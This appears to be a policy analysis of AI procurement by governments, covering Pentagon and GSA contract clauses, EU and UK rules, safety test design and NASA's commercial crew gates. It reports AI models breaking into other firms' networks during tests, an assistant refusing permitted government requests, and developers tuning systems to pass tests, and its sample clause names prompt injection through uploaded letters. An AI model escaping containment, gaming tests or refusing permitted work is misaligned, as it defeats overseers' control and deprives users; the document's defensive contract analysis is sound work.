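The Defense Department sent its guidance, dated 20 October 2026, to buyers across the armed services, several commands and the defence agencies (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Its three attachments are a form for choosing how much documentation to demand, standard wording for solicitations, and standard wording for contracts. John Tenaglia, who signed the guidance, wrote that compliance with the president's order and M-26-04 is mandatory but that each part of the department may adapt the wording to its own purchases. M-26-04 only encourages agencies to apply its principles to national security systems, so the mandatory requirements presumably apply to the department's ordinary office systems.

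MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported that contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output may have broken the principles. The guidance also covers subcontractors that help provide the AI. It treats the terms as material, so the department can act against a vendor that fails to make a required correction. The guidance sets no department-wide deadline of its own.

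Three weeks may be reasonable for a dispute over whether an answer was slanted, but it would be far too long if an assistant were disclosing personal records. A buyer who adapts this procedure for safety faults should shorten the period and add a right to stop using the system while the vendor prepares its reply.

The freedom to adapt the wording also has drawbacks. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reported that officials could apply the broad language unevenly and that it might deter smaller, nontraditional contractors. The Pentagon's other transaction agreements were meant to attract those firms.

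Security requirements have a separate legal basis in Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025. It directs the department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover risks including insider threats, tampering, supply chain weaknesses and theft. It is meant to apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, with stricter protection for the most capable systems. It is also meant to build on existing standards, including the department's cybersecurity certification scheme.

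This is the American provision closest to the requirement that a developer protect its weights. But it instructs the department, and a company is bound only when a contract term or an amended acquisition rule imposes the duty. The act required a status report to Congress by mid-June 2026, not a finished rule. The October guidance implements the neutrality order, so it does not impose the duty either. Until a contract clause puts the framework into force, buyers have to write their own terms for protecting weights.

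Section 1532, which covers supply chains, directs the department to keep its systems free of AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and certain other foreign sources, and restricts contractors' use of such AI in defence work. Officials can easily check compliance at award if the bidder names its models, but compliance doesn't show how safely an American model behaves.

### The GSA clause: three drafts in seven months

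GSA released the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026. It gave suppliers two weeks to comment and planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of contracts in the next update. According to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), industry asked for more time, and GSA moved the deadline to 3 April and left the clause out of that update. GSA (2026) published a second draft on 17 June to gather comments before deciding how to proceed, and held a listening session in July. It issued the final version on 28 September.

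| Subject | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI capabilities in general | Contracts in which a language model processes government data | Purchases in which the language model is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out of it |
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Narrower | A licence to use the model, with more protection for the contractor's technology |
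| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Screening based on risk | Some limits remain, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
| Other companies involved | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the two principles | The two principles remain | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual accuracy and admitting uncertainty |
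| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | The contractor pays reasonable costs, without a cap, if it broke the neutrality terms | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have overridden the suppliers' commercial terms. It would also have barred a system from refusing a request because of the company's "discretionary policies", which could have reduced safety. GSA added that this would not require a company to retrain its model or alter the weights, so a company could have kept the refusals it had trained into the model. But it might have had to switch off the filters around the model, and it could not have relied on a usage policy like the one OpenAI attached to its Pentagon award.

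Another term in the March draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts, as far as possible, to carry out OMB directives issued during the contract whenever the government requested it. Bidders would have had to set prices that covered directives not yet written, or risk the government taking advantage of them once they were committed to the contract.

By June GSA had withdrawn the licence for any lawful purpose. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also lists a protection for trade secrets, a cap on the cost of removing a system, and a requirement to give the contractor notice and a chance to correct a fault before terminating for cause. PilieroMazza, a law firm, found the draft's scope narrower but its duties far more detailed and easier to enforce. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules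 for LLM Contractors* (2026) that the duties would extend down the whole supply chain, to developers and operators that had not signed the main contract.

Suppliers objected to these duties. The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, welcomed several of the June changes, but PSC (2026) called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models and asked GSA to phase the clause in. A company that publishes its weights may have no agreement with the contractor that later uses them, so the contractor can't pass the duties on to it by contract. An executive at the chip company Nvidia summarized the suppliers' position as "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (FedScoop, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

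GSA largely accepted this in September, and the principle is sound for data protection, because a company that never handles a claimant's file cannot leak it. But many safety requirements depend on how the developer trained the base model before any government data arrived. If another company hosts the model, the developer may handle no government data and so have no obligations under the clause. An agency that cares about that training has to ask the contractor separately for evidence about it.

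Groups outside the industry also objected to the neutrality terms. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, and its partners argued that an undefined neutrality standard could make models less accurate and less safe, and that letting the government test against its own benchmarks would invite political pressure on developers. GSA dropped most of the language about unbiased principles and partisan judgements but kept the part about accuracy. The government may still run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses.

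M-25-22 requires secret tests because they are harder to game. But officials could abuse them, since a supplier cannot easily contest a result if it never sees the questions. An agency could reduce this risk by telling suppliers what each test measures and letting an independent body see the questions.

In the first two drafts, the government could suspend a system until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. The final clause broadened this right, so the government can suspend use at any time without first proving a fault. Suppliers may have accepted this easily, since a customer that pays by use can stop using the product anyway. The right is of little use to the benefits office unless it has another way to answer claimants, because officials will hesitate to suspend a system if doing so would leave thousands of people without help.

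The 25% cap is based on the value of the affected order. If the benefits office bought its $50 million assistant in a single order, the developer would owe at most $12.5 million towards removing it after a termination for cause. If the office had split the purchase into ten equal orders and the fault affected one of them, the limit would be $1.25 million. The cap applies only to removal costs. In the earlier example, replacing the developer cost $30 million, and the office might bear most of that in either case. Because the cap limits an otherwise open-ended risk, the developer can account for it when pricing a bid.

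#### What the final clause requires

The final clause does not cover products in which AI is incidental, or AI that a contractor uses internally if the government neither receives nor uses it. In those cases, the clause drops out of the contract automatically unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a language model. If the model's provider announces that it will withdraw a version, the contractor has five business days to pass this on, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The contractor must report an incident affecting government data within 72 hours, and a material breach of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it. It has seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. Officials who want to test the weaker version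 before claimants encounter it should ask for advance notice.

Under the clause, a contractor can show that it has chosen its subcontractors carefully by producing their existing attestations, audit reports or a certificate from FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services. This keeps costs down, but it also means that much of the evidence comes from the companies under scrutiny, or from cloud security checks that were not designed to find a model's dangerous abilities.

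GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its own regulations without completing a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect for new solicitations on 19 October 2026. They may add it to existing contracts at their discretion, which is looser than the renewal rule in M-26-04. In November, Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) described the formal rulemaking as a separate process and reported plans to add the clause to GSA's main catalogue in a later update, so the terms could change again.

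#### What suppliers gained by responding first

GSA took 206 days to get from the first draft to the final clause, and no contract on those terms had to be renegotiated. If it had imposed the March version immediately, it would have discovered the same problems through refusals to bid, higher prices or disputes with companies that had already signed. Commenters also suggested ideas that improved the clause for the government. In July, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, proposed a test for information that reveals how the government works, and FedScoop found a similar definition in the final version.

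The bargaining differed from an ordinary contract negotiation. No supplier had an incumbent's leverage, which helped the government. But suppliers that would compete for orders had a common interest in lighter terms and could ask for them together. They won the most on duties that would have added costs to every sale, such as the ban on foreign components and responsibility for every other company in the chain. The government kept powers that cost suppliers little until it uses them. The changes are consistent with this account but do not prove why GSA made each one, and the agency did not plan to publish a line-by-line explanation.

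An agency drafting its own safety terms could copy this process while guarding against its bias. It could publish a draft while several companies still want the work, and ask anyone who objects to a duty what it would cost and what cheaper duty would give the same protection. It should also consult the people who would bear the harm, because claimants have no trade association to calculate the cost of a leak for them.

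### The European Union: model clauses now, legal duties later

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, so a version of the benefits assistant that judges claims would be covered. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical records and logs, make human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Authorities that use such a system have their own duties, including assessing its effect on fundamental rights. The act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

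These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists, such as benefits and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. They were delayed partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

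For many high-risk uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself and signs a declaration. Some biometric systems and regulated products need an outside body to carry out the assessment. A public buyer should therefore not assume that a declaration of conformity means an independent tester has examined the system.

Buyers can set requirements by contract before the legal dates. A group of public-procurement specialists supported by the European Commission has published model contract clauses for AI, which it updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They are voluntary and become binding only when a buyer attaches them to a contract. The full version requires the supplier to put risk management, data controls, documentation, logging and human oversight in place by delivery and maintain them during the contract,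 and it allows the buyer to audit compliance.

A city that buys a high-risk system in early 2027 could thus require by contract what the law would require only from December. It would then not have to retrofit logs or human oversight later. However, the city might pay for documents in one format and then need another when the standards are published. It can limit this risk by fixing the duty to provide documents when it awards the contract and allowing the format to change later at documented cost.

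The clauses leave price, liability, acceptance and payment to the main agreement, and the buyer has to fill in the annexes that describe the system's purpose, its data and the measures the supplier must take. If a city leaves an annex vague, its contract will require accuracy without specifying a level.

### The United Kingdom: JSP 936

The Ministry of Defence published its main rules on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), in November 2024. They apply to the ministry's military and civilian personnel, so a supplier has to follow them only as far as its contract requires.

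JSP 936 turns five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022 into working procedures. The principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, the mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Each main part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks of what they plan to build or buy, and the projects with the greatest risks need higher-level approval. The rules cover a system from planning and requirements through design, data, testing and use, and apply alongside the ministry's existing rules on safety, security and law.

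They have no equivalent of GSA's 19 October or OMB's option date. A team has to begin its assessment before it approaches suppliers and revisit it as the design, the data or the use changes. This suits a technology whose dangers often appear late, but bidders may have to name a price before the ministry knows what evidence it will want.

The ministry looks for a body of evidence that suits the system and its use, rather than a single certificate. For a system that could injure people, this normally includes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Much of that evidence can come only from the developer, which holds the training records and knows how the model failed in testing. If the contract gives the ministry no right to those records, its officials will still have to assess the system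 without them.

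## Writing safety requirements into the contract

Officials have to decide how to pay the developer before they draft any safety terms. The payment method determines who pays if there is more safety work than expected, and therefore how hard each side looks for faults.

### Who pays when safety work grows

Suppose the benefits office's developer expects the safeguard that separates claimants' records to cost $4 million. The developer's first design fails the tests, and the safeguard ends up costing $9 million.

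Under a fixed-price contract, the developer pays the extra $5 million. In the strictest version, the firm-fixed-price contract, the price does not change with the contractor's costs. This puts "maximum risk" on the contractor, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 16.2*. The developer therefore has a reason to keep costs down, including safety costs. Once it is over budget, it may interpret the requirement narrowly or stop looking for faults it would have to fix. Officials may interpret the requirement too broadly, because the extra work costs them nothing.

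Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the office pays the extra $5 million. In the common cost-plus-fixed-fee form, the developer has only minimal responsibility for costs and its fee stays the same, according to *Part 16* of the same regulation. The developer can therefore report a fault without losing money, but it also has little reason to finish and might run more tests than the risk justifies. The office now has the incentive to cut corners, and may cancel the last round of tests when its budget runs short.

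Under a milestone-based agreement, the office pays a set sum when it accepts a defined result. If the two sides set every sum at the start, the developer bears any overrun, as under any fixed price, and must also finance the work until the office accepts it. If they price each stage only when the previous one ends, the office will pay more for the safeguard but will know why. The developer will want milestones that are easy to reach, such as delivering a test report instead of passing the test. Officials may accept weak evidence if they need to show progress, or find reasons to delay acceptance if they are short of money.

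### When a fixed price works

A fixed price suits a requirement that officials can test before award. If each bidder already has an assistant, the office can run its 1,000 attempts on each assistant. Officials and bidders then know how far each one falls short, and the bidders can price the remaining work.

A fixed price suits a requirement much less well if nobody can yet test for it, such as resistance to attacks that nobody has invented. Suppose three bidders estimate the cost of that work at $4 million, $8 million and $12 million, and the true figure is $8 million. Their estimates are right on average, but the lowest bidder wins and starts $4 million short. Economists call this the winner's curse. The winner then has to absorb the loss, do less safety work or recover the money through later changes to the contract. With cost reimbursement, the same underestimate would cost the office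 money but would give the developer no reason to skimp on safety work.

One contract can combine both methods, since *Part 16* allows negotiated contracts of any type or combination of types. The benefits office could pay a fixed price for separating the records and reimburse, up to a ceiling, the hours engineers spend searching for new kinds of attack.

In the United States, that combination has become harder to arrange. Executive Order 14402 made fixed-price contracts the "default and preferred method of procurement", and the regulation's text changed to match on 1 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported. Guidance from the FAR Council, which oversees the regulation, also covers fixed-price contracts that buy a quantity of work (a "level of effort") instead of a result. In *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16*, the law firm Wiley expects delays to cost-reimbursement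 contracts because they now need approval from the head of the agency, who has limited power to delegate it.

Wiley points out that the approval rule does not cover a fixed-price contract whose extra fee depends on performance instead of cost. Officials could use such a contract to pay a bonus for good results in independent tests, which would give the developer a reason to keep improving the system after it had met the minimum. Negotiators of other transaction agreements, like those of July 2025, have more freedom.

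### Nine clauses for a safety schedule

A safety schedule is the part of a contract that gathers the safety terms in one place. It needs at least nine clauses.

| Clause | Purpose | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable requirement | Both sides can tell whether the developer has met it. | It names a quality, such as "robust", without a number. |
| Test method | Both sides know who tests which version, and how. | The developer writes the test and tunes the system to it. |
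| Evidence to be delivered | Officials can check the developer's claims against logs and results. | They receive a summary that they cannot check. |
| Access for assessors | Outside testers can examine the system and its records. | They may read documents but not test the model. |
| Incident notice | The office learns of a fault while it can still limit the harm. | The deadline runs from the day the developer "confirms" the incident. |
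| Notice of model updates | The office can retest before the public meets the new version. | The duty covers only changes that the developer considers major. |
| Power to stop work | Officials can halt development or use while they investigate. | Nobody has agreed who pays for idle staff, so officials hesitate. |
| Price of added requirements | The developer cannot charge whatever it likes for a later duty. | The price must be "fair", but officials cannot see the costs. |
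| Termination | The office can leave and still serve the public. | It can end the contract but cannot get its data back in a usable form. |

NASA's *Preparing and Evaluating Commercial Services Contracts*, a checklist for buying aerospace software, shows how detailed the evidence clause may need to be. It calls for records that link each requirement to the design, code, hazards and test results, so that an assessor can start from any of them and find the rest. An AI developer could keep such records for filters and access controls, but not for a model's refusals, because engineers cannot point to the weights that produce them. For refusals, the records would have to link the requirement to the training data and the tests.

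NASA also recommends holding safety-critical software from earlier projects to every safety provision that applies to new software. This matters for AI because most government systems reuse a base model, and the developer might otherwise argue that the model is exempt because it predates the contract. To avoid duplicating work, NASA accepts an equivalent industry standard if there is evidence that it is at least as strict. NASA advises buyers to tie milestone payments to approval of the developer's plans and other documents. For an AI system, buyers would be wise to tie the largest payments to test results, because even an excellent plan doesn't show that the system works.

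The parties have to agree on when the deadline in an incident clause starts to run. It should start when any of the developer's staff has good reason to suspect an incident. If it starts only when the company's lawyers have confirmed one, a deadline like the General Services Administration's 72 hours could in practice allow several weeks.

Officials are more likely to use their power to stop work if they know how much a pause will cost. Suppose the benefits office agrees to pay the developer $40,000 a day for idle staff, for up to 30 days, unless the developer caused the problem. An official who suspects a leak then knows that a week's pause will cost at most $280,000. Without an agreed rate, the official might wait for stronger evidence while any leak continues.

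The contract should also state which duties continue during a dispute, especially under other transaction agreements, which oblige the developer to keep working only if they include a clause requiring it. For safety, the most important duties to preserve are security fixes, incident notices and access to logs. A general duty to keep working could force a developer to keep running a system it believes is dangerous, so the clause should allow it to pause for a documented safety reason.

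The government can also end a standard contract for its own convenience, even if the contractor is not at fault, but it has to settle what it owes for the work so far. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* notes that the rewritten rules give contractors less than the year they previously had to submit settlement claims. Officials will therefore learn the cost of ending a contract sooner, but still only after they have decided to end it.

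### Turning a vague demand into a clause

Suppose a draft contract for the benefits office contains the sentence "the system shall be safe against misuse". The developer could claim to have complied on the first day, and the office could claim a breach after the first successful trick. A testable version might look like this, with invented figures throughout:

> By 1 March 2027, and before any claimant uses the assistant, an independent tester chosen by the office will make 4,000 attempts at each of four kinds of misuse: obtaining another person's record, changing another person's bank details, producing forged evidence for a claim, and making the assistant obey instructions hidden in an uploaded letter. An annex defines success for each kind. The tester will use the version intended for launch, with its filters and tools connected, and will not show the developer the attempts beforehand.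 The assistant passes if no more than three attempts of each kind succeed and it refuses no more than 1% of 4,000 ordinary requests. If the assistant fails, the developer may correct it and retake the whole test up to twice, with new attempts each time. Until the assistant passes, the office will withhold $10 million and will not launch it. If it has not passed by 1 September 2027, the office may terminate the contract for cause. The assistant must pass again before any change to its model, filters or tools reaches claimants.

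Each part closes a loophole:

- **The four kinds of misuse** prevent a later argument about whether, for example, forged evidence counts.
- **Separate limits for each kind** prevent a good score on bank details from hiding a bad one on records.
- **An outside tester with unseen attempts** prevents the developer from training the assistant to pass.
- **The launch version** prevents it from submitting a safer system than the one it will supply.
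- **The limit on refusals** prevents the cheapest solution, an assistant that refuses almost everything.
- **The dates** prevent the office from launching first and testing later, and the developer from correcting faults forever.
- **The test after each change** prevents an update from undoing everything that the office paid for.

The assurance a test provides depends on both its sample size and its threshold. If no more than three of 4,000 independent attempts succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 0.2%, at least for attacks like those in the test. A smaller test of 1,500 attempts with no successes allowed would give about the same assurance, but good developers would fail it more often. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 attempts on average, which is twenty times better than necessary, would have a 45% chance of failing at least one of the four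 smaller tests. With 4,000 attempts and three successes allowed in each test, that chance falls to about 0.3%. Bidders who understand this should charge less to cover the risk of failing by chance.

Retests create the opposite problem, because an assistant that should fail can pass by luck if it gets enough tries. An assistant with a true success rate of 0.2% has about a 4% chance of passing the test for one kind of misuse on a single try. With ten tries, that chance rises to 35%. The clause allows three tries in all, which keeps the chance to about 12%.

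A limit on the success rate of attacks is also a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. At a success rate of 0.2%, an attacker who tries 500 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The office should therefore have the assistant lock an account after, say, 20 suspicious requests, which cuts the chance to about 4% for each account.

Finally, the sum withheld must exceed the cost of the repair divided by the chance that the test catches the fault. Suppose the repair costs $6 million and the test has a 50% chance of catching the fault. If the office withholds $10 million, the developer's expected loss from skipping the repair is only $5 million, so a developer that thinks only of this payment would skip it. The office would have to withhold more than $12 million or improve the test. A weak test therefore requires a much larger penalty, and bidders will charge for that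 risk.

### What the Pentagon's agreements contain

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements are among the few frontier AI contracts that outsiders can even partly compare with such a schedule. Through its lawsuit, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages on the deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, many of them heavily redacted. The OpenAI pages include a later contract for use on classified networks. As of September 2026, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the equivalent papers for other companies.

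All four agreements have an information-sharing provision. The companies must give the Pentagon briefings on how their models perform, projections of trends and feedback on its AI strategy. Their engineers and policy experts also take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. The contracts schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict the dangers future models might bring.

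In return, the Pentagon may share sensitive material with the companies, including benchmark datasets for defence tasks. This should help them build more useful tools, but the Pentagon would need to hold back other data for its final tests.

The Intercept's account mentions no pass marks, test methods or deadlines for reporting incidents. Such terms may exist, because the government redacted the descriptions of deliverables it added after July 2025, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, possibly only because their classified-network contracts are still secret.

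The price of the added work is just as unclear. HigherGov shows that the recorded value of OpenAI's agreement has risen by only $1 since the award, so any payment for the extra deliverables may come through another agreement.

OpenAI published some of the February terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. The terms let the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The published text has one sentence on testing, which cites a Pentagon directive that requires rigorous verification, validation and testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. That sentence gives no threshold and no consequence for failure.

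The published terms are clearer about how OpenAI can check the department than about the reverse. OpenAI says it runs the model in the cloud, keeps full discretion over its "safety stack" (the filters and other protections), and uses classifiers to check that nobody crosses its limits on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It can also end the contract if the department breaks the terms.

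OpenAI also argues that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws as they exist today, so its limits would still apply if the law changed. The published excerpt gives a date of issue only for the weapons directive. It names the main surveillance laws by title without saying which version applies, and Congress has amended them many times. A drafter who wants to preserve today's rule should add "as in force on" and a date, or copy the rule into the contract.

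### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The released papers also include a demand that could conflict with those safeguards. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes modification P00003 of OpenAI's agreement. Its deliverables include testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

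An OpenAI spokesperson says that the document appears to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI rejected the wording, and that the signed agreement does not include it. The Intercept had asked for only final, signed documents, and none of those it received is labeled a draft.

A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first told The Intercept that the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. A Pentagon spokesperson then said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The contract of 27 February has the same heading on testing and refining mission models, but the government redacted all the text below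 it.

Outsiders cannot settle the question until they see the signed version of P00003. But OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording, so there is little doubt that the Pentagon wanted it.

The Pentagon's demand reflects a real need. An intelligence analyst has to read about violence, and a model that refuses to summarise an intercepted threat is useless for the job. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece in PJ Media, reports that court records describe Anthropic's Claude refusing some government requests of this kind. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards".

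The wording allows both readings because it counts every refusal equally. Suppose officials send a model 1,000 requests. Rules that both sides accept permit 950 of them and forbid the other 50.

| Version of the model | Permitted requests refused | Forbidden requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 48 | 8.8% |
| Retrained to make fewer mistakes | 5 | 48 | 5.3% |
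| Without safeguards | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A careful buyer should want the retrained version, but only the version without safeguards has a minimal refusal rate. A better clause would set two limits, for example that the model must refuse no more than 1% of permitted requests and at least 95% of forbidden ones. Of the three versions, only the retrained one meets both limits.

A contract that combined the disputed phrase with OpenAI's published terms would also contradict itself. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safeguards and does not provide models with their "guardrails off". Strengthening a filter might raise the refusal rate and breach the disputed phrase, while weakening it might break OpenAI's limits on use. The parties can resolve the conflict with an order-of-precedence clause, which states which term prevails.

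Two numbers and an order of precedence help only if the parties agree on what to forbid. The Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that its contracts would permit "any lawful use" of AI, LexBlog reported. Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in a challenge to broader federal restrictions. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

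While the appeals ruling stands, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's models out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. A developer that insists on a safeguard might therefore lose much more than the contract under negotiation. Other companies could respond by asking for fewer limits, or by moving their limits from the contract into the model's training and filters, where the buyer may find them harder to see. Moving the limits would be worse for officials, who would discover them only when the model refused a request. Officials can reduce that risk by asking every bidder, before awarding a contract, to list the lawful tasks its model will refuse.

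### Should developers forecast their own risks?

Khlaaf also objects to the forecasting duty in the July 2025 agreements. A former safety engineer at OpenAI, she told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She thinks the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. She also doubts that companies whose models broke into other firms' networks during tests are fit to help design safeguards, and would prefer independent assessment. Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* raises a similar concern, that industry leaders are gaining influence over the testing and oversight of technologies they have a financial stake in.

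The opposing argument appears in the contracts, which describe the labs as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of the next wave of development, which could help the department avoid being surprised. The developers do have information that nobody else does, including unreleased models, early test results and plans for future training. Without it, an outside assessor might miss a danger that the developer's engineers had already noticed.

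The break-ins are evidence that developers can fail to contain their own models, but they do not show that an outsider would have made better forecasts. Khlaaf's objection is strongest if officials use a forecast to decide whether a system is safe enough to use. In the contract passages that The Intercept quotes, the companies' role is to help the department understand and mitigate risks, not to decide whether a system is safe enough. The government redacted so much that it is impossible to tell whether anyone else is responsible for that decision.

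Officials can use the developers' knowledge without relying on their honesty if they make the forecasts checkable. They could ask a developer for the probability that its next model will complete a particular set of hacking tasks by a certain date, then have an independent assessor test the model on those tasks. They could grade the forecast with the Brier score, a common measure that squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the model completed the tasks in time, a developer that had forecast 10% would score 0.81, and one that had forecast 80% would score 0.04. A forecaster gets the lowest expected score by giving the probability it believes.

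Forecasting works only for questions somebody thinks to ask, so officials and outside experts should write the questions and let the developer add to them. The developer can also influence the result, for instance by delaying a model's release until after the forecast date. The contract should therefore require the assessor to test the developer's most capable model on that date, even if it is unreleased.

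## Certifying in stages

Officials who test a system only once, just before launch, find it hard to reject. Suppose the benefits office has paid $40 million of its $50 million contract, closed its old enquiry line and announced a launch date. If the assistant then fails its test, the office can't reject it without writing off most of that money and leaving claimants without help.

The office can avoid this by dividing approval into gates, where work or payment must stop until an official has accepted specified evidence. For each gate, the contract has to state what the developer must show, who decides, how long the decision may take and what the developer gets for passing. The developer might get a milestone payment or a permission, such as access to real claimants' records. A company with many other customers can probably wait for a payment, but it cannot try its assistant on real claimants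 until the office agrees.

Gates also give officials a date for settling whatever they left open at award. For example, officials can withhold one payment until they and the developer agree on the pass mark for the next gate.

Extra gates help only if each one tests something new. If five gates each have an independent 50% chance of catching a fault, about 3% of faults get through all five. But half get through if all five gates rely on the same test, because any fault that escapes the first gate also escapes the other four.

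### NASA's commercial crew programme

NASA used gates when it hired companies to fly astronauts. After it retired the space shuttle in 2011, it had to buy seats on Russian Soyuz capsules to reach the International Space Station. It wanted to replace the shuttle with a service in which companies would design and own the vehicles and NASA would pay for flights.

NASA funded the first designs through agreements outside the procurement regulations, much like the Pentagon's other transaction agreements, and could not use them to impose its safety requirements. So in December 2012 it signed separate contracts for certification plans with Boeing, SpaceX and Sierra Nevada, each worth about $10 million. Each company had to explain how it would meet NASA's requirements, which of its own standards it wanted to use in place of NASA's, what hazards it had found and how it would verify its safeguards.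 NASA could object to a weak plan before choosing a supplier. The three contracts together cost less than half a per cent of what NASA committed next.

In September 2014 NASA awarded Boeing and SpaceX firm-fixed-price contracts, worth up to $6.8 billion combined, to develop the vehicles and fly the first missions. The companies had to supply all the evidence for certification by 2017. Before certifying the vehicles, NASA would review their design, their readiness for a test flight with astronauts and their readiness for regular missions. It would pay the companies as they completed agreed milestones.

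One requirement was that the chance of an astronaut dying or being permanently disabled on any mission be no higher than 1 in 270. NASA could not have tested this by flying, which would have taken hundreds of missions, so engineers had to calculate it from models of what might fail. GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018) found that NASA had no consistent way of doing the calculation. Different parts of the agency used methods that could give different results, so the level of risk NASA was accepting could depend on which office presented the figure.

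The method used to calculate risk can determine whether a capsule passes. Suppose a hypothetical capsule has a 1 in 400 chance of losing its crew during launch or landing, and a 1 in 500 chance of losing them because debris hits it in orbit. The combined risk is about 1 in 222, and the capsule fails. If an engineer instead assumes that astronauts would notice half of the debris damage and come home in another vehicle, the estimated risk falls to about 1 in 286, and the capsule passes.

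GAO recommended that NASA settle the matter before certification, and NASA partly agreed. NASA set its risk tolerance for Boeing in August 2019 and for SpaceX in March 2020, and recorded that each company met the limit. By then both companies had been building their vehicles for about five years. Boeing was four months from its first test flight, and SpaceX was two months from launching astronauts. They had known the number from the start, but designed their vehicles without knowing how NASA would finally judge it.

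### How SpaceX and Boeing fared

NASA expected Boeing to be certified first. In April 2018, the programme's analysis gave an average certification date of December 2019 for Boeing and January 2020 for SpaceX, according to GAO.

| | SpaceX | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Award in 2014 | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Contract value in NASA's June 2026 audit | $4.9 billion | $3.7 billion |
| First test flight without crew | March 2019 | December 2019 |
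| First flight with astronauts | May 2020 | June 2024 |
| Certification | November 2020 | None by December 2026 |

In April 2019, one of SpaceX's capsules exploded during a ground test of its escape engines, with nobody aboard. The capsule design was about three years behind schedule when NASA certified it, and it has flown regularly since.

Boeing's Starliner capsule had trouble on every flight. In December 2019 a wrongly set mission clock made it fire its engines at the wrong time, and it never reached the space station. NASA classed the flight as a "high visibility close call" and said it would independently assess Boeing's repair plan before deciding whether the company had to repeat the flight. Stuck valves stopped a second attempt in 2021. Boeing repeated the flight at its own expense in May 2022, and Starliner reached the station despite thruster failures and helium leaks. In 2023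 engineers found a parachute fault and flammable tape around the wiring, according to 24tv.ua's *NASA назвала головну проблему Starliner*, a Ukrainian summary of the June 2026 audit.

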